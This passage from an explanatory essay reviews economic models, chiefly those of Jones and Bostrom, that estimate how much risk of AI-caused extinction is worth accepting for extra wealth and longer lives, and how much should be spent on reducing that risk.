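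The promised lifespan is also speculative, although Häggström agrees that a superintelligence that did what we wanted would probably extend life greatly. Suppose a successful launch has only a 1 percent chance of leading to 1,400 years and otherwise changes nothing. Life expectancy afterwards is then about 54 years, and the limit falls from 97 to 25 percent. Doubt about the lifespan weakens the argument, but only strong doubt would bring the limit down to a few percent. Ordinary medicine might also find ways to slow ageing. Bostrom accepts that this would justify a much longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

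### Wealth and extra years of life

Advanced AI might make people much richer as well as longer-lived. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for that wealth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

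In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction each year it is used. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about six times what the person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less to gain from further growth. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from a 1 percent chance of extinction then equals the 10 percent gain in consumption.

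If γ is 1, people reach that point only after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a 33 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both yearly risks to show how the model works.

In a second model, there is a single risk of extinction at the start, and AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

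| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth is worth little risk. If an average American's well-being is 6 today, no amount of money can raise it above 7. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a risk that builds up as the economy grows, and also finds that almost no risk is worth taking for faster growth when γ is above 1.

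Longer life has a much larger effect because it does not lose value in the same way. Avoiding death from cancer and avoiding death from AI are both ways of staying alive. In a simple example from Jones, people do not discount the future and AI doubles everyone's lifespan. The model then implies that up to a 50 percent chance of extinction would be acceptable, because a 50 percent chance of living twice as long gives the same expected lifespan. Bostrom thought few people would accept that coin toss, and the fact that the model allows it is a good reason to distrust the limits of 25 to 30 percent as well.

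Giving future generations much more weight can make Jones's model either more or less cautious. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because the model assumes that every later generation will live longer too. This increase depends on AI being the only way to lengthen lives. If medicine could do so a century later without the risk, those generations would gain little from an early gamble that could prevent them from ever existing.

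Jones admits that the calculations treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but many people think extinction is worse. If the model counted it as worse, the acceptable level of risk would be lower.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, or $5,000 a year if the danger is spread over 20 years. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing AI risk was worthwhile, even with no value placed on future generations. The right amount depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which is much harder to measure for AI than for a road junction.
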